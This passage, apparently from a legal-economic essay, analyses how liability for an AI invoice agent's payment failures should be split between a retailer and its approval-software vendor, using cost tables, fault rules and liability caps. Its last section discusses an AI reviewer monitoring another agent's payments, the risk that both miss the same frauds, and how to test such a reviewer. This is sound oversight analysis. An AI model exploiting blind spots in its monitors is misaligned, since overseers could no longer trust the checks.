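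Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow exception that would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but it wouldn't restore the money victims lose when blame shifts to them. The experiment also differed from a real trial, since each participant judged short written scenarios alone. None of the scenarios involved a separate oversight vendor.

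The main objection to joint liability is that a company with 1% of the fault may pay for nearly all of the harm because it is the one with money. Nguyen and colleagues report that, for certain discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

The law is also unsettled on how an agreement between the companies would affect an outsider's claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left this question open for cases with several AI agents.

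### What should each company have at stake?

The four principles leave open how large the vendor's share must be before it changes the vendor's behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure would cost $1 million. To help prevent one, the vendor can test every update before release for $24,000 a year, and the retailer can keep its limits, approvers and credentials in order for $25,000.

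| Who takes care | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Vendor only | 6% | $60,000 | $24,000 | $84,000 |
| Retailer only | 5% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $49,000 | $59,000 |

A court looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the retailer, whose care costs $1,000 more than the vendor's but prevents more losses. If the retailer bears all the losses, it takes care and the vendor doesn't. The total cost is then $75,000 a year, which is $16,000 more than necessary.

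#### Why a fixed split fails

Now suppose the contract divides every loss in fixed proportions, regardless of who was careless. Taking care costs the vendor $24,000 and lowers the chance of a loss by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the vendor only if its share of the loss is more than $600,000. The retailer's care lowers the chance by five points, so the retailer needs a share above $500,000. That leaves the vendor less than $500,000, which is too little to make its care worthwhile.

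No division of $1 million can satisfy both conditions. The retailer takes care only if the vendor's share is below $500,000, and the vendor takes care only if its own share is above $600,000. Between those amounts neither company takes care, so a contract that assigns 55% of losses to the vendor and 45% to the retailer produces the worst result in the table.

The usual cap of one year's fees has much the same effect as a very uneven split of liability. With $60,000 at stake, the vendor would have to spend $24,000 to reduce claims by an average of $2,400 a year.

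#### Why a fault rule can work

Suppose instead that a careless vendor pays the whole loss up to its liability cap, and the retailer bears the loss in every other case. If the retailer takes care, a careless vendor has a 5% chance of paying. It is worthwhile for the vendor to spend $24,000 to avoid that risk once the cap exceeds $480,000.

The retailer can then expect the vendor to be careful, so it will bear any loss that still occurs. Spending $25,000 cuts the retailer's chance of losing $1 million from 6% to 1%, which reduces its expected loss by $50,000 a year. Both companies therefore take care, and the total falls to $59,000.

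The vendor would want a higher fee for this, because its expected costs would be $21,000 a year higher than under the $60,000 cap. The retailer's would be $37,000 lower, so a $30,000 fee increase would leave both better off.

A careless vendor pays even when the retailer was careless too, which may seem unfair. Splitting the loss equally when both were careless would also make both companies take care in this example. But the vendor would then have a reason to search the retailer's records for mistakes after every loss.

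#### Holmstrom's result on teams

Fixed splits fail in a way that resembles a theorem in economics. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied groups in which people can see what the group produces but not how hard each member works. As Rasmusen (1987) restates the theorem, no contract that divides exactly what the team produces can get every member to choose the efficient level of effort.

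*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why. Since nobody knows who slacked off, a fall in output has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them, and those cuts add up to more than the lost output. The retailer and the vendor have the same problem, because deterring both takes more than $1.1 million and there is only $1 million of loss to divide.

One solution is to make the team members together bear more than the loss, which Border calls "breaking the budget". If a regulator's fines brought the vendor's total cost to $620,000 and the retailer's to $520,000, both would take care, and the extra $140,000 would go to the government. The two companies can't achieve this by paying penalties to each other, because any penalty one pays goes to the other.

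The fault rule avoids the problem differently. It bases liability on who was careless as well as on what was lost, and Holmstrom's team has no information about who was careless.

The theorem doesn't apply exactly to this example because members of Holmstrom's team can work slightly more or less, while each company here either takes care or doesn't. A fixed split could therefore work with different figures. If the vendor's care cost only $15,000, the vendor would have to bear more than $375,000 of the loss before it took care, and a contract that assigned it $450,000 would make both companies careful.

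#### What if nobody can prove fault?

The $480,000 figure applies only if the retailer can always prove that the vendor was careless. If it could prove this only 60% of the time, the cap would have to exceed $800,000. Below 48%, even making the vendor liable for the full $1 million wouldn't be enough.

Courts can also blame careful vendors by mistake. If they blamed 80% of careless vendors and 20% of careful ones, the cap would need to be above about $632,000. The rest of this section uses a cap of $650,000, which leaves a little room for both kinds of error.

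Disputes about fault also cost money, but probably less than the rule saves. If each company spent $150,000 on lawyers after every loss, and the yearly chance of a loss were 1%, their combined legal fees would average $3,000 a year, compared with the $16,000 saved.

"Careful" is harder to define. Haykel notes that courts have few clear standards for judging how companies develop and deploy AI. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that a vague standard can lead people to take too much care or too little. The contract can reduce this problem by listing specific precautions, such as letting a test request expire before each release, so that whether the vendor took them is a yes-or-no question.

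The example also assumes that both companies know the figures, can afford to pay and care only about average costs. A small vendor that one claim could bankrupt may care about more than its average costs.

Proving fault takes good logs, and a vendor that could escape liability by losing them would have a reason to be careless with them. Haykel proposes that if an injured person shows that the harm came from a departure from published good practice, the AI developer should have to prove that it wasn't at fault. The retailer's contract could set a simpler rule, under which the vendor is presumed careless if it can't produce the records it was paid to keep.

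### Who should do what

The principles work better together than alone. The deployer should answer first to outsiders, and the vendor should be fully answerable to them for harm that its own carelessness helped to cause. Between the two companies, every task needs one owner. If the vendor is careless with approvals, enforcement or logs, it should pay up to $650,000, and the retailer should pay the rest.

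For the retailer's invoice agent, the duties would look like this:

| | Approval routing | Enforcement | Logging | Precedent or proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rule?** | The retailer names the approvers and sets the timeout. | Only the retailer can change the threshold and the daily limit. | The retailer decides what to record and how long to keep it. | Precedent for enforcement: brokers' exclusive control of their limits. The rest is a proposal. |
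| **Who runs it?** | The vendor delivers requests, and the retailer's managers decide. | The vendor | The vendor records, and the retailer keeps its own live copy. | Precedent: card merchants may outsource work but not accountability. The live copy is a proposal. |
| **What evidence does the vendor owe?** | The result of an expired test request | The result of a forbidden test payment, and a list of changed settings | One test payment traced through every log | Precedent: card providers' duty to show evidence. Repeating the tests after each major update is a proposal. |
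| **What happens if it fails?** | The software refuses the payment and alerts a second approver. | Payments above $10,000 stop, and staff take over after two hours. | The agent makes no payments above $10,000 until logging returns. | Proposal, except that banks already set limits on disruption. |
| **Who pays?** | The vendor, if it misdirects a request or treats silence as approval; the retailer, if its list is wrong | The vendor, if its software breaks a rule; the retailer, if the rule is missing | Whoever lost the records has to disprove fault. | Proposal |

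The precedents come from regulated industries, so the retailer would have to write these terms into its contract. It would have some bargaining power on the first three rows, because vendors that sell to banks or card merchants already accept similar terms. Few vendors will readily accept the terms in the last row, because they go far beyond the usual cap of one year's fees.

The $650,000 cap should apply only to these three functions. If the vendor's monthly report arrives late or its website goes down, the ordinary $60,000 cap is enough. A narrow exception is also easier to insure, because the insurer can test the functions it covers.

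### Who would pay in each version of the failure?

The table shows how the two companies would divide the $1 million loss under the proposed contract.

| Version | Vendor pays | Retailer bears | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No rule covered the payments | $0 | $1 million | The vendor had promised to check for missing limits. |
| B. Nobody answered | $650,000 | $350,000 | The retailer had chosen "continue" itself after a clear warning. |
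| C. The approver stopped reading | $0 | $1 million | The vendor supplied the approver, or failed to send a promised warning about rushed approvals. |
| D. The payment bypassed the vendor | $0 | $1 million | The vendor knew about the credential and said nothing. |
| E. The logs are missing | $650,000 if the vendor lost them, otherwise $0 | $350,000 or $1 million | Bank records show that version A or D occurred. |
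| F. Somebody broke into the vendor | $650,000 | $350,000 | The vendor proves that it took the agreed precautions. |

Version B is the most debatable because the retailer left a former manager on its list. The vendor still pays more because it sold a payment-approval product whose default setting skips approval. This depends on the vendor having promised in the contract that silence will never count as approval.

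Baum and colleagues' classification of failures supports some of these results. The person in charge is responsible for missing or unsuitable rules, and for not checking what the agent did. The provider is responsible if its software can't represent a rule or doesn't enforce it. Version A is clearly a case of a missing rule. Version B doesn't fit either description well, because the software followed its settings and the vendor's fault was choosing that setting for everyone.

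In version C, the retailer as a company is responsible for the loss. Disciplining the manager would do little good if the next manager also got 200 requests a day.

Version E gives each company a reason to keep its own records. Suppose the vendor loses the log but the bank can show that the payment used the forgotten credential. That disproves the presumption, so the vendor pays nothing towards the $1 million, though it still owes the cost of reconstructing the records.

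In version F, the vendor has to prove that it took care, because the retailer can't see inside its systems. It would probably fail to prove this if it had left a key unrevoked, as in the LiteLLM case. If the vendor had replaced its keys and isolated its build system but was breached anyway, the retailer would bear the loss. This may be hard on the retailer, though both companies would have been careful, and the retailer can limit the damage through its bank or buy insurance.

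The retailer bears at least $350,000 in every version, so it has a reason to keep a daily limit at its bank whatever the vendor promises.

### A small buyer with no bargaining power

A bakery that pays $3,000 a year for the same approval software has to accept the vendor's standard terms, which cap liability at $3,000. It won't get a $650,000 cap at that price, and it would be unreasonable to expect one.

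The bakery can best protect itself by limiting how much it can lose. If its bank refuses transfers above $20,000 a day, it can't lose more than that in one night. The vendor's ordinary cap then covers 15% of a $20,000 loss, compared with 6% of the retailer's $1 million loss.

The bakery would still struggle to tell a safe vendor from a careless one. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that when customers can't judge the risk, a careful firm gets no reward for its extra spending, so only liability gives it a reason to take care. Firms take proper care under any liability rule if customers can judge the risk, because careless firms lose business.

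This is a good argument for setting some minimum terms by law. For example, the law could make a vendor liable for up to ten times its annual fee, whatever the contract says, if its software releases a payment that the customer's rules should have stopped. The bakery could then recover all $20,000. If this happened to one customer in a hundred each year, the claims would cost the vendor about $200 per customer, or 7% of the fee. Vendors would probably pass that on, but most bakeries would pay $200 a year to avoid the risk of losing $20,000.

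Regulators can also improve contracts without regulating vendors directly. Reed and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to get certain promises from outsourcing suppliers, such as to report serious problems and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A bakery could benefit if an oversight vendor found it simpler to offer those terms to everyone, but the vendor doesn't have to.

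Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about performance, because agents can behave unpredictably. Vendors of approval software have less reason to resist, because an agent's unpredictability doesn't affect whether an expired request stops a payment.

### A vendor with thousands of customers

The earlier example assumed that the vendor spent $24,000 to protect one customer, but some precautions, such as a safer default, protect every customer at once. Even under the usual $60,000 cap, a $24,000 precaution of this kind would save the vendor an average of $2,400 a year in claims from each customer like the retailer. With 11 such customers, it would pay for itself, as long as they could prove their claims.

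A large vendor therefore has better incentives than a small one, but it can also fail all its customers at once. With 2,000 customers paying $60,000 each, it takes in $120 million a year. If a faulty update cost every customer $1 million, their claims under a $650,000 cap would total $1.3 billion. Like a start-up with little money, the vendor couldn't pay, so a higher cap wouldn't make it more careful.

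Releasing updates in stages would help more than raising the cap. If the vendor gave each update to 20 customers first and waited a few days, a fault that appeared in that time would lead to claims of at most $13 million, which an insurer might cover. In their contracts, customers could require staged releases and proof of insurance for that amount. The first 20 customers would take more risk than the others, so the vendor should rotate them or charge them less.

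Once many important companies depend on one vendor, there is a case for regulators to supervise it directly, as Britain does with critical suppliers to banks. Reed and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to combine information from so many firms, and that foreign governments may object when their companies come under another country's rules. It would also be useful to have a simpler rule requiring the vendor to tell its other 1,999 customers within a day if one customer's test shows that expired requests go through.

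### An AI reviewer in place of a person

Replacing the retailer's manager with an AI reviewer removes one reason to trust an approval. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a careless human approver risks losing a job or reputation, and knows this before deciding. An AI system has no job or reputation to lose. Engineers can change it or switch it off after a mistake, but the people and organisations around it bear the consequences.

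DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and audit it. The checks also need to fail in different ways. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes one bad payment in 1,000, and the reviewer misses one bad payment in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one payment in 20,000 will be bad and get through. If both overlook the same kinds of fraud, the reviewer may catch few of the bad payments, and the figure could be close to one in 1,000.

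An AI reviewer also makes fault harder to prove, because it isn't obvious whether a vendor whose reviewer catches 95% of bad payments has been careless. For this service, the retailer could reverse the rule and have the vendor pay for every wrong approval, up to its cap, unless the retailer was careless, for instance by supplying an outdated list of account numbers.

Schäfer and Schönenberger call this strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. With the earlier figures, it makes both companies take care if the cap exceeds $600,000, so a $650,000 cap would still be enough. Nobody would have to prove what went wrong inside the model. The vendor would pay for some losses even when it had been careful. This would cost it up to $6,500 a year on average, which it would presumably add to its fee.

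The retailer should test the reviewer with known bad payments before handing over any approvals. Zhang and Xu show that when tests are imprecise, a certifier that wants to be confident has to set a stricter standard. A reviewer that wrongly approves 1% of bad payments has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 such tests without a mistake. The retailer would therefore need about 300 tests without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the true error rate is below 1%, and another 300 after the vendor changes the model. The test payments also have to resemble the frauds the retailer will face, which is difficult when criminals keep inventing new ones.

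Some unsafe reviewers will pass anyway, so Zhang and Xu want monitoring, liability and suspension powers to continue after certification. DeBardeleben would also match trust in a system to what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. A $12,000 payment to a familiar supplier is a reasonable place to start, because the supplier can take an overpayment off the next invoice. A $1 million payment to a new account should still go to a person, with enough time to read the invoice and phone the supplier.
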